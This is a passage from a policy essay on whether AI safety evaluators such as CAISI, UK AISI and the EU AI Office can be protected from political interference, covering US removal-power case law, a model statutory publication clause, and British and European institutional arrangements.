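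Such a rule slows a president down but doesn't stop him. In October 1973 Richard Nixon wanted to fire Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in, but a Justice Department regulation protected Cox. The attorney general resigned rather than dismiss him, and the deputy attorney general also refused. The third official in line fired Cox, and the public reaction was so fierce that Nixon had to accept another prosecutor. A Commerce secretary who refused to fire an AI director might provide similar help, but only if voters or Congress cared nearly as much. Inferior officers also work under a superior's supervision, so a secretary who couldn't fire the director might still overrule him.

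The Court might not uphold even this much. Roberts approvingly quoted James Madison's description of a chain of dependence running from the lowest officers up to the president. At the hearing, the government's lawyer did not deny that his reasoning extended to inferior officers, and perhaps to career civil servants. Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was exceptionally broad and made no exception for civil-service protections. However, the majority did not overrule *Morrison* or call the 1886 decision a mistake.

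The engineers who run the tests depend on civil-service law for protection from dismissal. An agency can generally dismiss an established employee only for a reason connected with the work, and must give advance notice and a right of appeal. Most new employees wait one or two years for those rights, which is a long time in a unit that has to hire quickly. The law also excludes jobs that determine or advocate policy from these protections.

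In 2026 the administration widened that exception. Gorsuch cited a new rule that applies it to tens of thousands more positions in both executive and independent agencies. A manager who decides which dangers to test for, or drafts advice on whether safeguards are adequate, is easier to reclassify than a programmer who measures whether a model can write malicious code, because the programmer doesn't obviously make policy. The manager can also do more to soften a report.

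Dismissed workers who keep their appeal rights usually take their cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Its members had removal protection, and Sotomayor listed the board among the agencies that *Slaughter* put in doubt. If she is right, a president could replace the people who decide whether his officials dismissed a tester lawfully.

### A promise to respect cause

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2026) thought Congress probably lacks the power to create an independent AI commission, though he didn't rule it out. If the commission can't be legally independent, he suggested, the president might publicly agree to dismiss its members only for cause. Courts couldn't enforce this promise, but Sunstein thought it could still be important.

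There is some precedent for this. The statute that created the SEC contains no removal protection, yet for decades presidents acted as if it did, and the commission was independent in practice. A president who broke a public promise would at least have to explain why, and developers, investors and journalists would notice. On Lohmann's account, the promise would make an override politically harder even if courts did not enforce it.

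But presidents respected the SEC's independence when lawyers of both parties assumed that Congress could protect commissioners from removal. After *Slaughter*, lawyers can no longer assume that. A promise also binds only the president who makes it, and he could technically keep it while moving the commission's staff to the White House, as the administration reportedly planned to do with CAISI's officials.

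Congress might try to give the promise some legal force by requiring the president to give notice before a removal, instead of requiring cause. The law on inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing either. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them because he could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later.

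## Can a statute give an expert body the final word without removal protection?

A law can assign a decision to an official whom the president can dismiss at any time. In 1833, Andrew Jackson wanted to take the government's deposits out of the Bank of the United States, but the bank's charter gave that decision to the Treasury secretary. The secretary opposed the plan, so Jackson moved him to the State Department. His successor also refused, and Jackson dismissed him. The third secretary, Roger Taney, gave the order within days. The Senate later censured Jackson and refused to confirm Taney.

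Jackson got his way, but it took months and everyone could see that the decision was his. Statutory delegation could similarly delay a president who wants to override an AI evaluator, and it could make his responsibility for the decision visible. The courts have made it hard for Congress to protect the evaluator much more than that, at least where the expert's decision binds a company.

### Could the president make the decision himself?

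Jackson assumed he needed a secretary's signature, but some lawyers think a president can order the official to sign or make the decision himself. Attorneys general gave conflicting advice on this throughout the nineteenth century, and the Supreme Court has never settled it.

Kagan (2001), in *Presidential Administration*, accepted that Congress may bar the president from directing a decision, but thought it must do so explicitly. If a law provides only that the Commerce secretary shall decide, she would read it as choosing among the secretaries, all of whom still work for the president. She compared this to naval regulations that let a captain run his ship, which nobody would take to mean that the captain's commander can't give him orders. She made an exception for independent agencies, because Congress had deliberately set them apart.

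Stack (2006) argued in *The President's Statutory Powers to Administer the Laws* that a president may direct a decision only when the statute names him. He noted that Congress has long passed laws that give a power to an official and expressly subject it to the president's control. The express wording would be unnecessary if every delegation already included that control. Kagan had written that such laws would defeat her argument, but that she knew of none. Mendelson (2011) examined the evidence in more detail in *Another Word on the President's Statutory Authority Over Agency Action* and sided with Kagan, concluding that one cannot tell from Congress's choice of wording whether it wants the president to direct an executive agency.

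The law professor Robert Percival took a position close to Stack's in a 2001 article, arguing that the power to fire an official doesn't include the power to make the official's decisions. Legal Planet's *Pushing Back Against Presidential Power* (2017) concluded that, in practice, an agency head should be able to make the White House choose between accepting the political damage of a dismissal and leaving the agency alone.

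An official who doesn't want a fight will often spare the president that choice. *The DIY Unitary Executive* gives the example of air pollution, where the law requires the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set the limits she judges necessary for public health. In September 2011 Barack Obama asked its head then, Lisa Jackson, to withdraw a stricter limit on ozone, and she did. The agency did not adopt a stricter limit until 2015. Heinzerling, in *A Pen, a Phone, and the US Code*, replied to Kagan that presidents use their power over agencies to delay or stop action as often as to prompt it. Delay would be especially effective in AI, because a developer can release a model and replace it with a better one while officials are still discussing the first.

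*Slaughter* strengthened the case for presidential direction. Kagan had based Congress's power to exclude the president on the old removal cases, which she thought were almost certain to remain the law. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the most important of them and wrote that officials like the trade commissioners "exercise the President's power, not their own". A government lawyer could argue that Congress can't forbid a president to use his own power. Scholars who believe in a fully unitary executive, such as Prakash (2009), already held that view.

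But the majority relied heavily on *Myers*, the 1926 postmaster case. Chief Justice Taft wrote there that some duties might be so "peculiarly and specifically committed" to one officer that the president couldn't overrule him, though the president could still fire him afterwards for deciding badly. Jackson was in roughly that position in 1833. A clause that only requires an AI evaluator's director to sign the finding is much safer than one forbidding the president to give the evaluator any instructions, which would face a serious challenge today.

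Who signs a decision also affects how courts can review it. Kovacs, in *Constraining the Statutory President*, explains that agencies must give reasons for decisions that bind the public, and courts can strike down arbitrary ones. These rules come from the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Supreme Court decided in 1992 that the president isn't an "agency" under that law. If Congress gave the power to block a model to the president by name, he could use it without giving reasons. If Congress gave it to the Commerce secretary instead, the secretary would normally have to give reasons that a court could review, even if the idea came from the White House.

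### A patent board and a health task force

Under *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), Congress probably could not give an expert panel the final word by forbidding anyone else in the government to change its findings. The case concerned patent judges, who can cancel patents that the government should not have granted. The Commerce secretary appointed them, and no superior could reverse their rulings. Five justices decided that this gave the judges too much power, because only officials appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate may make a final decision of that kind for the executive branch.

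A lower court had tried to fix the problem by taking away the judges' protection from dismissal. The Supreme Court instead left that protection in place and let the patent office's Senate-confirmed director review any of their rulings and substitute his own, so the judges no longer had the final word. The Court also objected that the director could already steer a case without reviewing it, such as by choosing which judges heard it, which let him get the result he wanted without taking responsibility.

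The panel in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) was a task force of 16 volunteer experts who rate preventive health care. Insurers must cover the services it rates highly, at no charge to patients. The statute governing the task force says that members and their recommendations shall be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". A Texas company that objected to covering HIV-prevention drugs argued that members with so much power needed Senate confirmation.

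Six justices disagreed because they thought the health secretary controlled the task force. He could dismiss its members at will, since Congress had not limited that power. He could also review and block a new recommendation before it bound insurers, which took at least a year. The word "independent" in the statute did not remove either power. The task force's recommendations therefore kept their legal force, but only because the secretary could overrule them. Within two weeks of the ruling, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then the secretary, postponed the task force's next meeting.

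Congress would face the same choice with an AI panel, and neither option would free the panel from executive control. Suppose a law bars developers from releasing any model that nine experts rate as dangerous. If the Commerce secretary appoints the experts, the secretary or another Senate-confirmed official must be able to review the rating, and the secretary can also fire the experts unless the law clearly says otherwise. If the president appoints them with the Senate's consent, their rating can be final within the executive branch, but under *Slaughter* the president can dismiss them at will.

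A statute can probably set the terms of the override. It could give the secretary 14 days to reverse a rating in writing, with published reasons, and let the rating take effect if the secretary did nothing. The secretary then couldn't protect a developer just by failing to act, as a Treasury secretary can under the emergency-lending rules. No court has tested such a clause, and judges might object if the deadline were too short for a real review. If the panel only issued reports and its findings had no automatic effect, its members would probably not count as officers, and *Arthrex* wouldn't apply.

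### How much can Congress hand over?

If Congress only told experts to "make AI safe", the law would be vulnerable for a different reason. Congress has to set the policy and the limits of the power it delegates. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court applied this test generously. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect money from telecommunications companies to pay for services in rural areas, schools and poor households, without fixing the amount. Six justices found the law gave enough guidance. Congress could probably leave the exact thresholds in an AI law to officials if it specified the harms to prevent and the evidence they should consider.

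The FCC also relied on a private company to calculate how much money the programme needed. The Court accepted this because the commission remained in charge and made the final decision. Private auditors could likewise test AI models for the government, but their conclusions would not bind anyone until an official adopted them.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance needs clear permission from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to stop the EPA from using the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity supply away from coal. An agency that tried to license every frontier model under an old consumer-safety law would face the same problem. If Congress wants somebody to be able to stop a training run, it should write that power into the statute explicitly.

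Drafting has mattered even more since *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If a statute restricts models that pose a "severe risk" and doesn't define the term, judges will decide what it means. Congress can keep much of that decision away from judges by expressly directing a named official to define the term through testing. A court would then check that the official stayed within the law's limits and reasoned sensibly. Courts also still defer somewhat to agencies on questions of fact, such as how well a model can write malicious code.

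### White House review of independent agencies

Ronald Reagan began requiring executive agencies to send major regulations to the White House budget office for review in 1981. Presidents mostly left the independent commissions out of this system until Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14215 on 18 February 2025. The commissions must now submit significant regulations for review before publishing them and consult White House staff about their priorities. The budget director can adjust how they spend their money. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

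An AI commission's safety rules would therefore go through White House review even if the White House never contacted its members. A test report on one model isn't obviously a regulation, so the review requirement might not cover it. But another part of the order probably would affect the report, because it makes the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on everyone in the executive branch. If a statute required an evaluator to publish its "findings", the attorney general could say that a one-paragraph summary was enough, and the evaluator's lawyers couldn't officially disagree.

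Congress could exempt a new body from the review. Kagan noted that it did so for several sets of executive-agency rules in 1981. But when Reagan signed the law, he said he wouldn't read it as limiting his responsibility to supervise the officials concerned. A president can also get around an exemption by treating an issue as a national security matter. Galvin (2024) found that presidents have increasingly used national security directives to shape domestic and economic policy.

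### Rules that bind an official who can be fired

After *Slaughter*, Congress can still set general procedural rules for agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) observed that the Supreme Court has never questioned this power. Such rules are only as strong as the means of enforcing them, which vary a lot. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

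| Rule | Who could sue | How soon a court might act |
|---|---|---|
| A duty with a deadline | Someone harmed by the delay, such as a developer waiting for a test | Months, and the court may simply set a later date |
| A technical finding before any restriction | The restricted developer | Days or weeks, if it asks for an emergency order |
| A duty to publish | People entitled to the information who need it, including watchdog groups | Several months |
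| A duty to notify Congress | Probably no private person, and rarely a single member of Congress | Usually never, so committees must use hearings and budgets |
| A duty to give reasons | A company or group harmed by the decision | Several months to more than a year |
| Money for several years | Perhaps only the head of Congress's audit office | Possibly after the money has expired |

The Supreme Court enforced a mandatory duty against a president's appointee as early as 1838. Congress had ordered the postmaster general, Amos Kendall, to credit some mail contractors with whatever sum a Treasury lawyer decided they were owed. Kendall credited only part of it, and the justices made him credit the rest because a duty of this kind is subject to the law "and not to the direction of the President". Courts can likewise order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, such as issuing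 a report by a deadline, but they generally can't tell it what to conclude. An administration can still meet the deadline with a thin report, or remove the staff needed to write a better one.

Congress can give a missed deadline consequences without requiring a lawsuit. If the law kept a model off the market until the evaluator reported, developers would have a strong interest in making sure the evaluator had enough staff. They would instead benefit from a slow evaluator if the law let them release the model once the deadline passed.

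A statute could forbid the government to restrict a model until a named evaluator has found, on published evidence, that the model meets a defined standard of danger. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could not have taken Fable off the market after only a day of phone calls, unless the law had an exception for emergencies. But a strict requirement can also keep a regulator from acting. In 1989 the EPA banned most asbestos products after ten years of work. Two years later a court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency hadn't shown, as the law then required, that a less burdensome rule would be inadequate.

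An executive can avoid a finding requirement by choosing a compliant evaluator or using a different law. The export-control statute that Commerce relied on in June exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on notice and court review. A new AI law would have to explicitly apply its finding requirement to export controls on models too.

Courts can enforce a duty to publish even against the White House. Congress had required the White House budget office to post its decisions on releasing money to agencies, but the office took the website down in March 2025. Two watchdog groups sued in April, a judge ruled for them in July, and the site was back in August. The budget office had argued that publication would expose internal deliberations, and an AI evaluator's superiors could make the same argument against publishing test results.

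Courts have given less support to independent reporting to Congress. In 2008 the Justice Department considered a law that required the privacy officer at the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress without letting superiors comment on or amend the reports first. It advised that the law couldn't prevent the president and his staff from reviewing the reports. An administration that follows this advice can edit a report that Congress wanted to receive without changes.

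In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights, but the record showed that he had wanted the question before he looked for a reason. A developer could rely on the ruling to challenge an official who blocked its model out of political hostility but cited security.

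The rule is much less useful to people who want the government to act. Courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law unless the statute gives them a standard to apply. A court is therefore less likely to overturn an official's decision to ignore a dangerous model than a decision to block a safe one. To correct this, the law would have to require the official, when the evaluator makes a certain finding, to either act or publish a refusal with reasons, and let people at risk challenge the refusal.

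Congress can protect an agency's budget by appropriating money that stays available for several years or by letting the agency draw on fees. In late August 2025, the Trump administration asked Congress to cancel about $5 billion of foreign aid, most of which would expire at the end of September, and withheld the money while the request was pending. The Supreme Court let it keep withholding $4 billion and said that aid groups probably couldn't sue under the relevant budget law. That law lets a president withhold funds for 45 days, so money with three years left would still have been available afterward.

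Secure funding doesn't help if an agency's head refuses to use it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 its acting head, Russell Vought, who was also Trump's budget director, told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

The Congressional Research Service also suggested requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or more than a bare majority to agree. On a commission split three to two between the parties, a rule of four votes would mean that the president's side needed at least one vote from the other party. The president could respond by firing the opponents, leaving the commission unable to act. That happened to the National Labor Relations Board, which couldn't decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed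 one of its members. Paralysing an AI commission would keep new models off the market if developers needed its approval before release, but would leave it unable to block new models if developers could release anything it hadn't forbidden.

### A clause on publication

The halt to CAISI's reports in June 2026 broke no law, because no law required CAISI to publish. Congress could change that with a short clause:

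> (a) The Director shall publish the findings of each evaluation, including the test results, within 30 days after testing ends.
>
> (b) The Director may withhold a finding only if the Secretary of Commerce certifies to the committees that oversee the Center that publishing it would create a specific security risk, and explains the risk.
>
> (c) A certification covers one evaluation and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it.
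>
> (d) If the Director withholds a finding without a certification, a person harmed as a result may ask a federal court to order the Director to publish it, and the court shall decide within 30 days.

The clause names the secretary rather than the director of NIST because the director might also be running CAISI, as Arvind Raman was in November, and could then certify his own reasons for silence.

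If CAISI had finished testing a model on 1 June, it would have had to publish by 1 July. The National Cyber Director could no longer have prevented that with a phone call; the White House would have needed Howard Lutnick to sign a certification for that model, and another at the end of September. He might well have signed both, since he signed the letter that took Fable offline. But the committees would have had his name and his reasons from the start, instead of asking in August why the reports had stopped.

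If Lutnick had refused to sign and CAISI had still published nothing, a hospital that used the model or a researcher who studied its weaknesses could have sued in July. A suit by a merely curious citizen might have failed, because the Supreme Court requires plaintiffs to show real harm even when a statute lets them sue. A court could have ruled in August under the 30-day limit, but without it, a case as slow as the one about the budget website would have ended in November, when the model might already have had a successor.

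An administration could still get around the clause in several ways. It could keep the 30-day period from starting by leaving every test unfinished, so the period should start no later than a set time after CAISI first gets access to the model. It could move the testing to the National Security Agency, so the clause should cover every civilian model that any federal body evaluates. The secretary could also sign the same vague certification each time. Judges are reluctant to second-guess national security claims, so Congress might ask its own audit office to read the withheld findings and tell the committees whether the stated risk was real.

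Stopping CAISI from testing less would be harder. Developers provide their models voluntarily, and some might refuse if they knew every result would become public within a month. A statute that required publication would also have to require testing, and probably give CAISI a legal right of access to the models.

The bank charter that Jackson had to work around in 1833 contained a similar clause. It required a Treasury secretary who moved the deposits to give Congress his reasons, and Taney did. The Senate voted that his reasons were unsatisfactory, but the deposits did not go back to the bank.

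## How independent are the British and European evaluators?

The British Parliament could protect UK AISI's director from removal and give the institute a duty to publish without risking a ruling like *Slaughter*, but it has done neither. UK AISI has no statute, so ministers can direct it about as freely as the White House directs CAISI. The European Union has given its evaluator much stronger legal powers, but that evaluator is part of the European Commission, the EU's political executive.

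### A testing body without a statute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up UK AISI in 2023, and it was part of the technology department until July 2026. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported that Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, abolished the department on his first day and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. No law set which department the institute belonged to, so he could move it without asking Parliament. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

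In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and changed what it studies. *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (McKeon, 2025) reported the department's statement that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Sunak had included bias among the risks it should explore. Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change. Elected ministers can reasonably choose which risks to study with public money, but the director had no legal ground to refuse.

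According to Mint's *AI oversight*, the institute has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, far more than CAISI has. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), but a later chancellor could take the money away.

Even so, UK AISI has kept publishing while CAISI has been silent. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, disclosed that testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. The report also showed some progress by developers, as the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours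 between model generations. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute did not intend the report to recommend policy. That probably helps it keep publishing, since ministers have less reason to suppress test results than criticism.

The staff have some general legal protection. A civil service code, which Parliament put on a statutory basis in 2010, requires officials to base their advice on evidence. Anyone can request unpublished findings under freedom of information law, though its exemptions for national security and commercial interests would probably cover many of them.

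UK AISI can't compel a developer to do anything. In February 2026 a member of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which British regulators could block a dangerous system before anyone used it. He cited a data law's conditions on automated decisions and said most regulators check compliance after release (Joint Committee on Human Rights transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The government later rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for use in an emergency (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

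### The promise of 2024

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Kyle told technology companies that the planned bill would also turn the institute into an "arm's length government body", as eWeek reported.

Some British arm's-length bodies have their own statutes, but others, called executive agencies, remain legally part of a ministry, so the label alone does not guarantee independence. Britain's medicines regulator is an executive agency, and its licensing decisions legally belong to ministers. In practice, ministers leave the science to the regulator, and in December 2020 they accepted its recommendation to authorise Pfizer's Covid vaccine. UK AISI could become independent in the same way, but its independence would depend on ministers continuing to choose not to intervene.

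The government never introduced the bill. A witness said in evidence published by UK Parliament that ministers had delayed even the consultation, and that people expected the bill to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". When an MP asked Narayan in February about putting UK AISI on a statutory footing, he replied that its access to unreleased models was already unparalleled, so he saw no reason to change its design, though he would keep it under review. His answer covered the institute's access and capabilities, but not whether it needed protection from ministers.

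Pressure for a law grew in the autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called for an AI bill and a single independent oversight body with power to set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explained in *AI & Human Rights* that the body would also be able to test systems before release and withdraw risky ones. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee's chairman that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that by October the government was "examining stronger legal protections".

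In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) proposed a different arrangement, in which ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, UK AISI would supply the evidence, and a separate statutory regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause risky training and prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The government still had no bill before Parliament.

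Under the business committee's plan, ministers, whom voters can remove, would decide how much risk is acceptable. The same ministers would also control the institute that measures the risk. A minister who wanted to approve a model could openly raise the limit or privately press the testers to report a lower number. To prevent the latter, Parliament would have to protect the testers from ministerial pressure as well as create the regulator.

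### How Parliament protected its forecasters

Britain has already insulated its economic forecasts from executive direction. Chancellors used to publish their own, which were often too optimistic, and in 2010 the government handed the job to a new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Like UK AISI, the OBR produces evidence and can't block decisions. But a 2011 statute gives it "complete discretion" in how it does its work. The law also bars it from considering what would happen under alternative policies, which keeps it out of most political arguments.

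The Bank of England, by contrast, makes binding decisions. The chancellor sets the inflation target, and a committee at the Bank sets interest rates to meet it. The Treasury can override the committee in "extreme economic circumstances", but no government has done so.

| | UK AISI | OBR | Bank of England, on interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None | Act of 2011 | Act of 1998 |
| Removing the head | Ordinary civil service rules | The chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs | The Bank's board needs the chancellor's consent and a cause such as unfitness |
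| Information | Developers share models voluntarily | Legal right to relevant government information | Legal power to demand data from banks |
| Publication | UK AISI and ministers choose | Must publish its reports and put them before Parliament | Must publish decisions and minutes |
| Ministers' power to overrule | They can give instructions | They can disagree, but can't rewrite a forecast | A Treasury order, which lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve |

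The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) was independent, but its statute let the chancellor announce tax cuts without asking it for a forecast. An AI law could easily repeat this weakness. In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. Investors sold British government bonds, partly because they couldn't see how he would pay for the cuts, and he lost his job three weeks later.

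Parliament changed the law in 2024 so that the Treasury must request an assessment from the OBR before it announces any very large permanent tax or spending measure. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must produce one anyway. Temporary measures in an emergency are exempt. An AI statute could likewise require a test whenever a release is planned, so that a minister couldn't avoid a bad result by never commissioning one.

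### Would distance cost the institute its influence?

UK AISI's success inside government is the strongest reason to leave it where it is. Transformer attributed some of the institute's influence to its links with other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's interim director in 2025 came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. It gained another link in September 2026, when the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the new AI Taskforce. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* described both the taskforce and the institute as central to Burnham's government.

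Two months later, on 30 November, the prime minister told a parliamentary committee about a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before, and his office published the letter. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted the institute's warning that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. No American president has given CAISI's findings such public attention.

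But Burnham wanted an international agreement on AI, and the letter helped his case. If the institute had told him that his policy was making Britain less safe, he could have kept the letter private. Leung's two jobs raise a similar difficulty, because she advises on policy and also helps run the body whose tests may show whether the policy works.

Legal protection also wouldn't require UK AISI to work at much distance from ministers. OBR staff work with Treasury officials throughout each forecast. A Treasury representative may attend and speak at the Bank of England's interest-rate meetings, but can't vote. A statute could protect UK AISI's findings while its staff stayed in the Cabinet Office building and briefed the prime minister every week.

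Other countries have different arrangements. France's institute, INESIA, has no legal identity. It coordinates existing public laboratories under a secretariat that answers to the prime minister. Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute, so the testers work for the university and a minister would have to go through it to discipline them. The government could still threaten their funding.

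A company may also be willing to share an unreleased model with experts who will help fix it, but hesitate to share it with officials who can fine the company. That supports the business committee's idea of keeping the tester and the regulator separate, but it does not justify leaving the tester under ministers' control.

UK AISI's closeness to British ministers also didn't help when Washington objected. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official called this the policy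 for "every new frontier model". But UK AISI had tested Mythos in April, so either the policy was newer than he suggested or American testers had tested Mythos first.

By then the institute had missed the chance to test one model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, although UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*). On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

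So the American executive could interrupt a British evaluator's work by speaking to two American companies. Protecting de Zoete from removal would have made no difference. Parliament could require developers to provide a model for testing before they sell it in Britain, which would give them a commercial reason to resist a request from Washington. But if Washington turned the request into an export control, developers would have to obey, and British customers might lose access to the model.

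### The European evaluator is the Commission

The European Commission set up its AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, inside the department for digital policy. The AI Act defines the office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. Under Article 88, the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

The EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a French president couldn't lawfully order the AI Office to drop a case against a French developer. But the office's staff work for the commissioners, who, like ministers, also negotiate trade deals and promote industry. The law does little to insulate the office from the commissioners.

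The AI Office's powers are far stronger than those of UK AISI or CAISI. Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model when a developer's documents don't settle whether it is complying, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. It must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to run the tests. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse.

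A scientific panel is the most independent part of the system. Article 68 requires its members to be independent of AI developers and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or is capable enough to come under the stricter rules. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

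After an alert from the panel, the Commission may use its powers but doesn't have to. Article 90 itself sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't require anyone to publish the alert. The Commission also selects the panel's members, for renewable two-year terms, so it could decline to reappoint an expert who had embarrassed it. Hanretty and Koop found governments doing this with agency heads.

A small amendment would make the panel's alerts harder to ignore. The law could give the Commission 30 days to open an evaluation or publish its reasons for refusing, with dangerous technical details removed. Commissioners would still decide, but people outside the Commission would learn of the panel's warning.

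### How much could an EU agency decide?

The EU could instead move the AI Office's work to a separate agency, but its courts limit how much discretion such an agency can have. The limit comes from a 1958 ruling by the European Court of Justice. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that evened out scrap metal prices for steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the levies it had to pay. The court ruled that the High Authority could delegate "clearly defined executive powers" whose use it could supervise strictly, but not discretion so wide that it amounted to making economic policy, because that would shift responsibility away from the institution the treaty had chosen.

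In 2014 the Court applied this *Meroni* doctrine less strictly in a case about short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares in the hope that the price will fall. An EU law allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban the practice in an emergency. The Court upheld this power over Britain's objection that it gave the agency too much discretion. The law specified which threats justified a ban, what factors ESMA had to consider and whom it had to consult, and it made every ban temporary. Courts could also review ESMA's decisions.

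An AI agency would probably pass the same test if its powers were similarly narrow. The law could let it suspend a model for three months if specified tests showed that the model gave substantial help with a biological attack, and if national authorities hadn't dealt with the danger. A power to ban any model whose risks outweighed its benefits would be much more doubtful, because the agency would be choosing how much risk Europe should accept.

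European and American law therefore pose different obstacles to creating an independent body. After *Slaughter*, Congress can give a commission broad powers but can't stop the president from firing its members. The EU can protect an agency's leaders from dismissal but must closely define what they may decide.

### What "complete independence" requires

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". These authorities mostly supervise AI products in their own countries, such as systems that sort job applicants. The requirement doesn't apply to the Commission's supervision of frontier models, where independence from political pressure would matter most. Article 70 also sets no rules for dismissing the head of an authority.

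EU law is much stricter about data protection authorities, which must act with "complete independence". The Court of Justice explained what that means in cases against three countries.

In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany because state governments could supervise the data protection authorities that oversaw private companies. The Court reasoned that the mere risk of political influence could affect the authorities' decisions, even if no government had actually interfered. Germany argued that democracy required ministerial control. The Court answered that parliaments could still choose an authority's leaders, define its powers and require it to report to them.

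In 2012, the Court ruled against Austria over the independence of its data protection commission. The commission's managing member was a federal official supervised by a superior, its office was part of the Federal Chancellery, and the chancellor had an unconditional right to information about its work. The law already protected members from instructions, but the Court didn't think that was enough, because an official whose career depends on a superior's assessment may do what the superior wants before anyone gives an order.

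In 2014 the Court ruled against Hungary, which had replaced its data protection office with a new authority and ended the commissioner's six-year term early. The Court held that a country can restructure an authority but must let its head finish the term unless the legal grounds for removal are met. Otherwise any government could dismiss a troublesome regulator by reorganising the office. The ruling came more than two years after the commissioner had left and did not reinstate him.

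UK AISI would clearly fail this test, because it sits in the Cabinet Office much as Austria's commission sat in the Chancellery, and the AI Office would fail it too. European legislators could apply the standard to AI evaluators by writing it into the AI Act, but courts can't simply import it from data protection law. The standard may also be stricter than an AI evaluator needs. For example, an absolute ban on a prime minister's right to information would stop the institute from warning him privately about a model that could attack hospitals next week.

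### Interference on the public record

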